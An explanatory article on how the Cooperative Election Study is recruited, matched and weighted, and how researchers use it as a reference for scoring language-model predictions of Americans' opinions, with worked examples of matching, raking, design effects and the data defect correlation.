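# The Cooperative Election Study as a Benchmark for Language-Model Predictions of US Public Opinion

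## What the survey is and what it means to score a model against it

The Cooperative Election Study (CES) is a national online survey of American adults. A group of universities runs it every year, and the polling company YouGov conducts the interviews. In election years about 60,000 people take part, answering questions about their votes and about policy on abortion, guns, immigration, health care and other issues. Researchers have recently started using it to check whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can predict how Americans answer such questions. They ask the model what share of a group would give each answer, compute what share of that group in the CES gave it, and treat the difference as the model's error.

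A question from the 2022 survey illustrates the procedure, though the model predicted the answers poorly. Respondents could select a statement that the United States should not get involved in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) gave the statement to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and had it answer as Americans of various ideologies, ages, genders and races. In the CES, support for American involvement was widespread and differed little between liberals and conservatives. GPT-3.5 predicted much less support overall and firm opposition among the very liberal. Answering as a young liberal man, it wrote that the country should not act as the world's police force. That was a reasonable guess about the American left during the Iraq war, but the model's training text ended in September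 2021, five months before the invasion of Ukraine.

If, hypothetically, 20 percent of very liberal respondents selected the statement and the model predicted 65 percent, the model's error for that group on that question would be 45 percentage points.

The shares of a group that choose each answer, here 20 and 80 percent, are the group's *response distribution*. A response distribution that comes from the survey and serves as the standard for a prediction is a *reference distribution*. For any group and any answer, the reference share is

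(summed weights of the group's members who chose the answer) ÷ (summed weights of all the group's members who answered).

A respondent's survey weight is how much that person counts in the results, and YouGov sets the weights so that the sample matches known population totals. If everyone had a weight of 1, a weighted percentage would be the same as an ordinary one.

### How the study works

Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard University designed the Cooperative Election Study to follow voters in the 2006 midterm elections. Polimetrix, a Palo Alto company that YouGov later bought, fielded it with the help of 39 universities. Over 36,500 people took part in the first wave, making it the largest survey of congressional elections until then. It was formerly called the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, and some papers still use the old initials, CCES. The study now includes more than half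 a million Americans interviewed since 2006.

The National Science Foundation pays for part of the Cooperative Election Study, and research teams pay for much of the rest, which is why the questionnaire is split in two. Each team buys interviews with 1,000 people. Half of the questionnaire is the team's own (the *team content*), and the other half is the *common content*, which every respondent gets. About sixty of these samples together provide 60,000 respondents for the common questions, more than hardly any single team could have afforded. For 2025, the study's *About & Methodology* page lists a price of $14,000 per 1,000 people, with extra respondents at $11 each. The participating teams keep the 2025 team data to themselves for a time. Outside researchers download the common content and usually test models on it.

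In even years, the survey has two waves. The first runs in the weeks before the election and includes two-thirds of the questionnaire. It covers political attitudes, demographic traits, views on bills before Congress, and how people intend to vote. YouGov recontacts the respondents after the election for the remaining third, which is mostly about the election. The common content takes about ten minutes before the election and five after. In odd years, the survey has a single wave in the autumn and a smaller sample, with 17,673 respondents in 2021.

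CES respondents come from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. YouGov picks panel members who resemble a random sample of the population. The CES later looks up its respondents in voter files, the official records of who has registered and who has voted. It has done this for every election-year survey since 2006, so researchers can use recorded turnout instead of what people say about their turnout. There are no such records of people's opinions on issues like abortion, so researchers have only respondents' own answers to the questions used in the model tests.

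### Why researchers chose it

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, chose the CES because it is large, high-quality, public and "fully granular", meaning that it has data on individual respondents. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, cite the number of respondents and how consistently the survey asks about a range of issues.

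The survey's sample size matters because most of these tests are about groups. Gong and colleagues sorted people into five classes of ideology, two of gender and two of race, which makes twenty *cells*, or combinations of traits, such as liberal white women. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would have an average of 50 people per cell. In a random sample of 50, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way at 95 percent confidence. With 60,000 respondents, the average cell has 3,000 people and the margin falls below 2 points.

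These are best-case figures, since real cells vary widely in size and weighting reduces precision somewhat. The 17,673 respondents that Shor and colleagues worked with included 121 Black Republicans. Even a perfect random sample of 121 people has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a 6-point gap between a model's prediction and the survey's figure for that group could be sampling error alone. A larger survey would have the same problem with smaller groups.

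The common content of the 2022 CES has nearly 700 variables, including demographic traits and votes as well as issues. Sanders and colleagues used seven of its questions in their first test, and Gong and colleagues later used 84. Shor and colleagues used the 30 closed issue questions from the 2021 survey. Many questions are a single line with two possible answers. For example, respondents say whether they support or oppose a proposal to "make abortion illegal in all circumstances", which the CES worded the same way from 2016 to 2020. Such questions are convenient for testing a model because its reply needs no interpretation.

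The data are also free. The Harvard Dataverse, an online archive, holds files for every year back to 2006, and anyone who registers can download the 2024 common content, the file behind *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026). A newspaper poll usually comes with whatever breakdowns the pollster thought worth printing. The CES file has a row for each person, so a researcher can decide years later to look at moderate non-white men, or at Republicans in one state, and compute the reference distribution in a few lines of code. (There is a price for this openness: a developer collecting training text from the internet can reach published CES results as easily as a political scientist can.)

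Statisticians treat the survey in much the same way in work that doesn't involve language models. *Multivariate MRP* (2025), a paper on estimating opinion in small groups from sparse data, uses shares computed from the weighted CES as its "ground truth". Gong and colleagues call the CES one of the most comprehensive political surveys, but they list uncertainty about how well it reflects what people really believe as a limitation of their study.

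### What the model has to do, and who wants it done

A language model has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations of text. To get a prediction, a researcher writes a request (a *prompt*) and treats the reply as data. Sanders and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write one-paragraph letters to the editor from people with specified traits, such as a politically moderate non-white woman between 45 and 60. Each letter was to begin with a number giving the writer's position on the survey's answer scale. They collected 100 letters for each of 80 combinations of traits on each of seven questions, 56,000 in all, and compared the numbers with the answers of CES respondents who had the same traits.

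In this method, *single-individual prompting*, the model answers many times, each time as one person, and the researcher adds up the answers. Shor and colleagues used profiles of actual CES respondents, so every simulated answer can be compared with a real one. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each question twenty times as a random member of each cell. They also tried a much simpler method, *direct distribution prompting*, in which the model gets a description of the group and the question and returns the percentages in a single reply. Direct prompting has become more common. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which tests sixteen models on surveys other than the CES, gives each model a description of the respondents, the question and its options, and asks for the percentage choosing each option. The models have no search tools, so they can't look up published results.

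Neither method involves asking the public anything new. The model's information about liberal white women comes from text that people wrote earlier, plus anything the researcher adds to the prompt. That is why the prediction for the Ukraine question was wrong, and why Berger, Schneier and colleagues, in *Using AI for Political Polling*, suggest letting simulated respondents read recent news before they answer.

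Pollsters are interested in simulated respondents because far fewer people now answer surveys. Berger and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of people who agreed to its telephone interviews fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* puts the share of Americans who now complete an interview by call or text at roughly 0.5 to 2 percent. Verasight is a survey firm with a commercial stake in the subject, but the direction of the change is not in dispute. Verasight also reports that Gallup and other pollsters have begun research on simulated respondents.

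Sanders and colleagues paid about $18 for the 56,000 answers from GPT-3.5. Getting as many from people would take 8,000 respondents answering all seven questions, which would cost $112,000 at the CES's 2025 rate of $14 an interview. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since $14 buys twenty minutes of a person's time and far more than seven answers, but correcting for that would not close a gap of about six thousand to one. Savings on this scale would matter most to those who cannot commission polls at all, such as the candidates and local governments with small budgets that Gong and colleagues have in mind.

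The difficulty of getting people to answer polls makes model predictions attractive, but it also affects the CES. The survey avoids the problem of unanswered phone calls by drawing on people who have already agreed to take surveys. Its accuracy then depends on the assumption that, after matching and weighting, these people answer much as everyone else would. If that assumption fails on some question, a model can match the CES well on that question and still mislead a pollster who relies on the model.

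### Predicting opinions and having them

Researchers also use the CES to study models' own political positions, which is easy to confuse with testing their predictions of public opinion. Researchers can check a model's estimate of the share of conservatives who support a ban on assault rifles against survey data, but they can't score the model's own position on the ban as right or wrong, because it isn't supposed to match any group's answers.

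Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 46 CES questions, told each to answer as an American voter, and placed the answers on the same political scale as those of the survey's respondents. They used the CES to measure each model's political position rather than its accuracy, so a position far to the left does not count as an error.

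A model that gives liberal answers when asked for its own views may still predict conservatives very well, just as a Democratic pollster may know Republican voters better than most Republicans do. A model's own leanings may also affect its predictions, but finding that out requires measuring both. Single-individual prompting makes the two hard to tell apart in the text, because the model writes "I oppose this" whether the researcher wants a prediction or the model's own position. The replies are predictions of a particular group if the researcher compares them with that group's answers, and a score against the CES measures how accurate such predictions are.

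### From people to scores

What a pollster would like to know is how far a prediction is from the public. A score against the CES measures how far it is from the survey. Write *m* for the share that the model predicts, *s* for the share in the CES, and *t* for the share one would find by putting the question to every adult in the group. Then

*m* − *t* = (*m* − *s*) + (*s* − *t*).

The score measures only the gap between the model and the survey, not the survey's own error. If the survey overstates support for a policy by 4 points, a model that predicted public opinion exactly would be scored as 4 points off, and a model that reproduced the survey's error would get a perfect score. This hardly matters when models miss by 20 or 30 points, since nobody thinks the CES is off by that much on most questions. It matters much more when the better predictions come within a few points of the survey,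 because the survey's error is then similar in size to the gap being scored.

The size of the second bracket depends first on who joins YouGov's panel and which of them take the survey, and then on the weights, which can correct the sample only for traits that somebody has measured. Changes to the answer options also matter. To put the Ukraine item to GPT-3.5, Sanders and colleagues changed "selected" and "not selected" to "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", but leaving a box blank is not the same as strongly disagreeing. Finally, the researcher has to choose a formula for reducing the two distributions to one number. A prediction with the right average but the wrong spread does well under one formula and badly under another.

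## How respondents are recruited, matched and weighted

YouGov builds the CES sample by recruiting volunteers, matching them to census records and weighting the result.

### Recruitment

Many CES respondents belong to YouGov's own panel. They have an account on the company's website, get notices when a new survey opens, and earn points they can exchange for gift cards. Others come through an online advertisement or another survey company, according to Schaffner and Kuriwaki's *Frequently Asked Questions* page for users of the data. In 2012, 90 percent of respondents used a desktop computer, but by 2018 a majority used a smartphone.

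YouGov describes its opt-in panel as nonprobability sampling. In a probability sample, the pollster knows each person's chance of selection and can use it to calculate how far off an estimate is likely to be. Nobody knows the chance that a given American will join YouGov's panel, except that it is zero for people who never go online. Users of the survey sometimes confuse the two methods, as when *Who cares about mental health?*, which reports an experiment on one team's 2024 sample, calls the CES method "a form of probability sampling". The procedure does include a probability sample of census records, but YouGov doesn't interview the people in those records.

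YouGov asks all its panel members standard questions, such as their race, education and year of birth, and stores the answers. Having this information in advance is one advantage of a panel, but some of it goes out of date. As Schaffner and Kuriwaki note in *Cooperative Election Study FAQs*, a person who once reported a Protestant denomination and later became Catholic can appear in the CES file with both answers. A researcher who turns rows of the file into profiles for a language model could therefore describe someone as both Catholic and Baptist.

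YouGov also interviews more people than it keeps. The Cooperative Election Study's *CES estimates on the 2024 presidential election* (2024), an early release, used interviews with 78,247 adults from October 1 to 25. The final file has 60,000, so YouGov dropped at least 18,000 interviews, some in quality checks and some in matching. It dropped a much smaller share for its *AFS Survey* (2022), when it interviewed 3,167 people and kept 3,000. A larger surplus helps because it leaves more people to choose from.

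### Matching

To begin matching, YouGov draws a random sample of records, called the *target sample*, from the American Community Survey (ACS), a very large annual Census Bureau survey. The 2024 CES used records from the 2023 ACS. The records describe real people but don't include email addresses, and many of those people would refuse an interview anyway. YouGov therefore looks for a substitute for each person among the volunteers who have completed the CES. These substitutes form the *matched sample*. YouGov has used this general procedure for the CES since 2006.

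The ACS records lack some traits that matter in politics, including whether a person is registered to vote. In an older account of its general method, YouGov says it fills such gaps by taking registration and turnout from a similar person in the Current Population Survey, another government survey, and religion, party and ideology from a similar person in a Pew Research Center survey. Errors in those surveys carry over into YouGov's records. *How to Use the Internet for Election Surveys* (Jackman and Rivers, 2008) reports that the Current Population Survey overstates registration and voting by about 2 to 3 percent. A later version of YouGov's account (YouGov, 2026) lists the 2020 CES itself among the sources for the voting data that YouGov adds to its records.

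To find a substitute, YouGov computes a distance between the record and each available respondent. The Cooperative Election Study uses a weighted Euclidean distance on registration, age, race, gender and education. For a record *i* and a respondent *j*,

D(*i*, *j*) = √[ Σₖ *c*ₖ (*x*ᵢₖ − *x*ⱼₖ)² ],

where *x*ᵢₖ is the value of trait *k* for the record, *x*ⱼₖ is its value for the respondent, and *c*ₖ is a number for how much a difference in that trait counts. The respondent with the smallest distance is the match.

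Suppose the record describes a registered Black woman of 34 with a four-year degree, and three registered women have completed the survey. In this example, a difference in registration, race or gender counts as 1, a difference in age is measured in decades, and a difference in education is the number of levels between the two people. Let *c* be 3 for registration, race and gender, and 1 for age and education.

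| Respondent | Difference from the record | Weighted sum of squares | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 43, four-year degree | 0.9 in age | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Black, 36, two-year degree | 0.2 in age, 1 in education | 0.04 + 1 = 1.04 | 1.02 |
| White, 34, four-year degree | 1 in race | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1.73 |

The 43-year-old is the match, although she is nine years older than the woman in the record and the white respondent differs only in race. If education counted half as much, the 36-year-old's distance would fall to 0.73 and she would be the match instead. The values of *c* used here are invented, because the CES methodology page lists the five traits but not their values. In its general account, YouGov reports that small changes to *c* mostly make little difference to the matching, but a large value forces a nearly exact match on that trait.

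YouGov repeats this for every record in the target sample. When the Pew Research Center tested a similar method, it put the records in random order and matched each in turn to its closest respondent.

### What matching assumes

A matched sample has the same ages, races and education levels as a random sample, or nearly the same. Whether it also has the same opinions depends on an assumption that YouGov calls *ignorability*. In symbols,

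E[*y* | *x*, in the panel] = E[*y* | *x*, not in the panel],

where *y* is an answer to a survey question and *x* is the set of matching traits. In words, among people with the same traits, those who join the panel give the same answers on average as those who don't. Registered Black women of 34 with degrees who take surveys for gift cards would have to hold the same views on immigration, on average, as those who would never consider it.

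YouGov calls this plausible in most cases because it matches on many variables. That argument is weaker for the CES, whose methodology page lists only five. Two people can match on all five and still differ in religion, income and interest in politics. The later weighting has to correct for some of these differences.

YouGov makes two other assumptions. The first, *smoothness*, is that average answers change gradually with the matching traits. Otherwise, a 43-year-old would be a poor substitute for a 34-year-old. The second, *common support*, is that the panel contains people across the whole range of those traits. YouGov gives computer use as an example of a failure, because every panel member has used a computer and so none can match someone who hasn't. If all three assumptions hold, estimates from the matched sample approach the true values as the panel grows.

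### Entropy balancing

Matching leaves some imbalance because a close match isn't always available. If the panel has too few young Black women, for instance, their matches will tend to be too old, like the 43-year-old in the example. YouGov corrects this with weights.

The CES methodology page names *entropy balancing* as the first method. It finds the weights that meet a list of population targets while changing the starting weights as little as possible. Formally, it chooses weights *w*ᵢ that minimize

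Σᵢ *w*ᵢ log(*w*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

subject to Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢₖ = *T*ₖ for every target *k*, with Σᵢ *w*ᵢ = 1 and no weight below zero.

Here *q*ᵢ is respondent *i*'s starting weight. To set a target for women, let *x*ᵢₖ be 1 for each woman and 0 for each man, and let *T*ₖ be 0.51. The weighted sample must then be 51 percent women. The CES sets targets for single traits and for combinations of traits, such as being a woman without a degree.

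The sum to be minimized is zero when every weight equals its starting value, and it grows as the weights move away from those values. Equal starting weights are the natural choice for a matched sample because each respondent stands in for one record. *Kpop* (2021), a paper on a related weighting method, also uses them for a Pew poll that came without design weights. With equal starting weights, minimizing the sum is the same as maximizing the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) states the problem in that form.

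The solution has a simple shape. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

*w*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ × exp(λ₀ + Σₖ λₖ*x*ᵢₖ),

so each trait multiplies a person's weight by a fixed factor, exp(λₖ). Being a woman might multiply it by 1.3 and having a degree by 0.7. The computer's job is to find the factors that meet all the targets at once.

Many other YouGov surveys use propensity scores for this step, so descriptions of YouGov's general method aren't quite accurate for the CES. In those surveys, the company pools the matched respondents with the census records, estimates how likely a person with given traits is to come from the records, and adjusts the weights in ten groups ordered by that likelihood.

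### Raking

After entropy balancing, the CES adjusts the weights to meet targets such as voter registration. The CES methodology page calls this step post-stratification, while Soler, in *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, a post on the study's blog, calls it raking. The two descriptions are compatible because raking is repeated post-stratification. Post-stratification multiplies the weights in each category by the category's target share divided by its current share. Raking does this for one trait at a time, cycling through the traits until all the targets hold.

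A small example shows why the weighting adjustments have to be repeated. Suppose 100 people take a survey: 35 male graduates, 25 male non-graduates, 15 female graduates and 25 female non-graduates. Men are 60 percent of this sample and graduates are 50 percent, but the targets are 49 percent men and 35 percent graduates. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.

The first adjustment is for gender. It gives each man a weight of 49/60, or 0.817, and each woman a weight of 51/40, or 1.275. Men now make up 49 percent of the weighted sample, but graduates still make up 47.7 percent. The second adjustment multiplies graduates' weights by 35/47.7 and non-graduates' weights by 65/52.3. This brings graduates to 35 percent but lowers men to 46.3 percent.

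| Total weight after each step | Male graduates | Male non-graduates | Female graduates | Female non-graduates | Men | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Gender | 28.6 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 31.9 | 49.0% | 47.7% |
| Education | 21.0 | 25.4 | 14.0 | 39.6 | 46.3% | 35.0% |
| Gender again | 22.2 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 37.7 | 49.0% | 35.5% |
| Education again | 21.9 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 38.0 | 48.9% | 35.0% |
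| Final | 21.9 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 37.9 | 49.0% | 35.0% |

More than half of the men in this sample have degrees, compared with three in eight of the women, so reducing the weight of graduates lowers the total weight of men more than that of women. The second pass corrects most of the resulting error in the gender split, and by the third both targets are met to within a tenth of a percentage point. Each male graduate ends up with a weight of 0.63, each male non-graduate 1.08, each female graduate 0.87 and each female non-graduate 1.52.

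These weights change the survey's results. Suppose 40 percent of the male graduates, 30 percent of the male non-graduates, 80 percent of the female graduates and 60 percent of the female non-graduates support a policy. Overall support is 48.5 percent without weights and 50.1 percent with them. A model that predicted 50 percent would be off by 1.5 points from the unweighted result and by 0.1 points from the weighted one.

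Raking solves the same problem as entropy balancing when the starting weights and targets are the same. Like entropy balancing, it multiplies each person's weight by one factor per trait. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* explains that repeated passes are guaranteed to converge on the maximum-entropy solution. In the CES, the two methods use different lists of targets.

That difference matters because a sample can meet its targets for single traits and still have the wrong combinations. In the example, women without degrees end up as 37.9 percent of the weighted sample, a figure that depends partly on who happened to take the survey. If the true figure were 34 percent, the sample would have too many of them even though its gender and education totals were correct. The CES's entropy balancing sets targets for combinations of demographic traits. Soler's list for the raking repeats age,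 gender, education and race but includes no combinations, so the combinations can shift slightly as the weights adjust to registration and past vote.

### Trimming and normalizing

A few respondents can receive very large weights because they belong to groups that are badly underrepresented in the panel. If 49 of the 50 respondents in a cell have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 12, that one person accounts for 12/61 of the result, and changing their answer would move the cell's figure by about 20 points.

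YouGov therefore trims large weights by reducing any weight above a limit to that limit. With a limit of 5, the same person would account for 9 percent of the cell. After trimming, the sample no longer meets its targets exactly, because the person's group had too few members to begin with. Soler used a limit of five times the average weight when making extra weights for small groups, but the CES's own weights may have a different limit.

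Last, YouGov *normalizes* the weights by multiplying all of them by the same number so that they average 1. This does not change percentages.

### The weighting targets, and the years they apply to

The choice of weighting targets probably matters more than the choice of weighting method. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested raking, matching and propensity weighting for the Pew Research Center on more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in vendors. They checked the results against 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. Adding political variables to the demographic ones reduced the average error by a further 1.4 points. The more complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points, and considerable error remained whichever variables and method they used.

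The same change shifted the estimate for an issue question of the kind researchers put to models. Support for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, was 51 percent when Mercer and colleagues raked on demographics alone and 46 percent when they added registration, party, ideology and evangelical identity. These weren't CES samples, but the 5-point difference came entirely from a decision about weighting and is as large as some of the prediction errors researchers hope to measure.

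CES weights use some political variables as well as demographics. The methodology page lists voter registration, vote choice and "born again" status, meaning whether people describe themselves as born-again Christians. The published descriptions differ in some details, partly because the method changes from year to year. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) describes the 2018 survey, and *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* the final 2024 file.

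| Survey | Weighting targets | Description from |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nation: age, gender, education, race, registration. States: election results | *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* |
| 2024, early release | Gender, age, region, education, race, education by race, home ownership, 2020 presidential vote | Cooperative Election Study |
| 2024, final file | Demographics and their combinations, then further traits including 2024 presidential vote | *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* |
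| No year given | Gender, age, race, Hispanic origin, education and their combinations, then registration, vote choice, "born again" status and others | Cooperative Election Study |
| 2016 to 2024 | Gender, age, race, Hispanic origin, education, 2020 vote and turnout, then a second round adding "born again" status and registration | Soler |

Soler's list can't be right for all the years it covers, because the CES could not have weighted its 2016 sample to the 2020 vote. It best fits the 2022 survey, on which Sanders and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, because 2020 was then the most recent presidential election. For 2024, the early release had to use the 2020 vote because the interviews came before the election, but the final file could use the 2024 result. The CES publishes a guide with each even-year file, and that guide is the authority for that year's survey. The 2024 guide covers sample matching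 on pages 14 to 19.

Whether the weights include the latest election result affects what a researcher can use them for. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) uses the general adult weights for 2020 and 2024 in order to rely only on information available before the election. If *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* is right about the 2024 weights, they don't meet that requirement.

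It also affects how far an accurate election figure supports the survey's other results. *Kpop* uses the 2016 CES as a stand-in for the electorate partly because the survey's post-election weights put Hillary Clinton 2.48 points ahead, close to the 2.3 points that the paper gives as the true margin. Such agreement is good evidence unless the weights depend on the election result. In that case the weighting itself produces the agreement, so it gives no independent evidence that the survey is right about abortion or guns.

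The CES weighting counts respondents as Hispanic if they identify as Hispanic in either of two questions, according to Schaffner and Kuriwaki. The first question asks for a person's race and lists Hispanic as an option. The second asks everyone who chose another option whether they are of Hispanic origin. Researchers who compare ethnic groups using only the first question leave out Hispanic people who gave their race as Black or white, so their Hispanic group is smaller than the one weighted to match the census.

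### Which weight to use

The data files contain several weight variables, and their names have changed in confusing ways.

| Weight variable | People it represents | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| "commonweight", 2018 onward | All adults | Questions from the pre-election wave |
| "vvweight", 2018 onward | Active registered voters | Results for registered voters only |
| Names containing "post", in 2012, 2016 and 2020 | People who also took the second wave | Any analysis with a post-election question |
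| Names ending in "_vv", 2012 and 2016 | All adults, voters or not | All analyses of those years |
| "weight_cumulative" | Adults in the combined file for all years | Analyses that should count each year equally |

"vv" stands for vote validation, the step in which the CES looks up respondents in voter files. In 2012 and 2016 it meant only that YouGov had computed the weights after this step, so the weights still covered non-voters. Since 2018, "vvweight" has left out everyone who isn't an active registered voter. The "vv" weights therefore cover different populations in different years, and Schaffner and Kuriwaki acknowledge that users often get confused.

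The post-election weights exist because some people who take the first wave don't take the second. If mostly young people drop out, the remaining respondents will be older on average than the population, even if the original sample was balanced.

Most tests of models on issue questions should use "commonweight", because the CES asks most of these questions before the election and the predictions are usually about American adults. If the prompt asks about registered voters, the reference distribution should be weighted with "vvweight". Otherwise the model's score will reflect the difference in opinion between adults and registered voters as well as any error in the prediction.

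### Nation, states and smaller groups

The CES designs its weights to represent the nation and each state, but not individual congressional districts, most of which have too few respondents anyway. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* narrowed the 2024 file to 22,061 people with a confirmed vote who had chosen one of the two main presidential candidates. The median district had 50 such voters, and the smallest had 12. Schaffner and Kuriwaki suggest that researchers who need district results build their own weights from estimates of each district's population. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* does something similar for 63 districts in Florida and Texas, combining census tables with survey answers on race, party and interest in the news.

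A state's figures can be imprecise even when the state has a target. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* analyzed roughly 50,000 respondents for 2024, including 4,222 from Texas and 88 from Wyoming. Even a random sample of 88 people has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Groups that are spread across states can have large samples that are still unrepresentative, as Soler found while studying blood donors. The 2024 survey has 5,157 people who said they had given blood in the past year, which is enough for precise percentages. But 53 percent of donors in Soler's sample were men, compared with 46 percent in figures from America's Blood Centers. The weights don't correct this difference because they adjust the share of men among all adults, not among donors.

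Soler raked five such groups to outside figures on their demographics. Raking raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote among federal employees from 48 to 57 percent, and the share of military personnel calling themselves conservative from 43 to 53 percent. These changes are large, but they may not all be improvements. Soler suspects that men are more likely to claim things they haven't done, and giving every male donor a smaller weight doesn't separate the real donors from those who falsely claim to have donated. For crime victims, the outside figures came from FBI reports, which cover crimes known to the police, while the survey relies on people's own accounts.

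Gong and colleagues tested models on cells that combine ideology with gender and race. The weights have targets for gender and race, but no published description lists one for ideology. The weights can therefore give white women the right total weight while the split between liberal and conservative white women still depends on who joined the panel. Weighting to the past vote helps, because vote and ideology are closely related, but it doesn't determine how many Democratic voters call themselves liberal rather than moderate. It also doesn't ensure that the liberals on the panel think like other liberals.

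### What weighting costs in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise because the result depends more heavily on some people than on others. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the loss. The effective sample size is

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of respondents when all the weights are equal. When the weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of *s*, it is *n* ÷ (1 + *s*²). The quantity 1 + *s*² is Kish's *design effect*, and weighting multiplies the margin of error by its square root. In the raking example, the 100 people have an effective sample size of 89. In the cell of 50 with one weight of 12, it is only 19. The main argument for trimming is that it raises the effective sample size, in this case to 39 when the weight of 12 is trimmed to 5.

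YouGov's *Policy Support* (2024), a non-CES poll of 1,177 adult citizens, shows how weighting reduces precision. Its weights ranged from 0.143 to 4.716, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.643. The design effect is 1 + 0.643² = 1.41, so the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 833 people. Without weighting, the margin of error would be 2.9 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 1.41 gives 3.4 points, the figure YouGov published.

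Weighting to more demanding targets usually reduces precision more. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) compares several sets of weights for 3,442 people in a study of American families. Raking to four demographic variables reduced the effective sample size from 1,435 to 1,301 for one set and from 1,273 to 1,082 for another.

Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers. When the weighting variables predict the answers well, as past vote does for many political questions, weighting can remove some of the random error, so the formula overstates the loss of precision. It also doesn't account for bias that remains after weighting.

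If CES weights varied as much as those in the YouGov poll, the 60,000 respondents would give about as much precision as 42,000 equally weighted ones, still far more than enough to estimate a national percentage. The margin of error for an average cell of 3,000 would rise from 1.8 points to 2.1. For the 121 Black Republicans in the 2021 survey, it would rise from about 9 points to nearly 11.

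## How far the weighted survey still is from the public

Elections are the main chance to check a survey of American political opinion against a full count. In October 2024, the Cooperative Election Study team published an estimate of the presidential vote based on the 78,247 interviews in its early release. Kamala Harris led Donald Trump by 51 to 47 percent among likely voters, with about 3 percent undecided. Trump won the popular vote by 49.8 to 48.3 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2024 Election by the Numbers* (2024).

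The estimate was 2.7 points too high for Harris and 2.8 points too low for Trump, so it missed the gap between them by 5.5 points. Chance can't explain an error that large, because the release had the equivalent of 48,732 likely voters after weighting each respondent by how likely they were to vote, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of less than half a point on each candidate's share. Undecided voters can't explain it either, because Harris would still have led by a point if all of them had chosen Trump. Other polls also overestimated Harris's margin, but by less. An average of 25 polls cited in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* had her ahead by 1.6 points. AP VoteCast, which interviewed more than 139,000 registered voters, had her ahead by 2.0 points late on the afternoon of Election Day, according to AP-NORC's *Assessing AP VoteCast 2024* (2025).

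The early release was already weighted to match the 2020 presidential vote, so it had about the right proportion of people who said they had voted for Trump in 2020. But it still had too few likely voters who supported him in 2024.

Researchers who test language models use the final file, which comes out several months after the election. For that file, the CES team cleans the data more strictly, improves the weights, and looks respondents up in voter files, so it doesn't have to predict who will vote. Soler and Schaffner, in *Trump built his support in 2024 by taking advantage of cracks*, count over 36,000 confirmed voters and more than 23,000 non-voters among the 60,000 respondents. The weighted file's agreement with the election result is weak evidence that the file is accurate if its weights include the 2024 vote. A comparison with the Pew Research Center (2025) study of 2024 voters wouldn't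 settle how accurate the file is, because Pew also weights its respondents to turnout and presidential vote.

The October miss is a better guide to the accuracy of the issue questions than the final file's agreement with the result. In October, YouGov had asked about the 2024 vote but could not yet use it as a weighting target, and it can never use opinions on abortion or guns as targets.

### The data defect correlation

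A formula from the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) explains how such a large sample can be so far off. It splits the error of any sample average into three factors.

Number the people in the population from 1 to *N*. For person *j*, let *y*ⱼ be 1 if the person would give a certain answer and 0 if not. Let *r*ⱼ be 1 if the person is in the survey and 0 if not. Write E for an average over the whole population. The true share is *t* = E[*y*], and the fraction of the population in the survey is *f* = E[*r*]. The survey's unweighted share is the number of respondents who give the answer divided by the number of respondents, or *s* = E[*ry*] ÷ E[*r*]. Subtracting,

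*s* − *t* = (E[*ry*] − E[*r*]E[*y*]) ÷ E[*r*] = Cov(*r*, *y*) ÷ *f*.

A covariance equals a correlation times the two standard deviations. Because *r* is always 0 or 1 and averages *f*, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). With *ρ* for the correlation between *r* and *y*, and *σ* for the standard deviation of *y*, the error becomes

*s* − *t* = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

The first factor, *ρ*, is the *data defect correlation*. It is zero if people who would give a particular answer are exactly as likely to be in the survey as people who wouldn't. The second factor shrinks as the survey covers more of the population. The third depends on how divided people are, and for a yes-or-no question it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when opinion splits evenly.

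Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, half of whom support a new road. A survey reaches 100 of them, 45 supporters and 55 opponents, so it puts support at 45 percent, 5 points too low. Here *f* is 0.1, the second factor is 3 and *σ* is 0.5, so *ρ* is −0.033. Most people would call a correlation that small negligible. It arises because 9 percent of supporters took part, compared with 11 percent of opponents.

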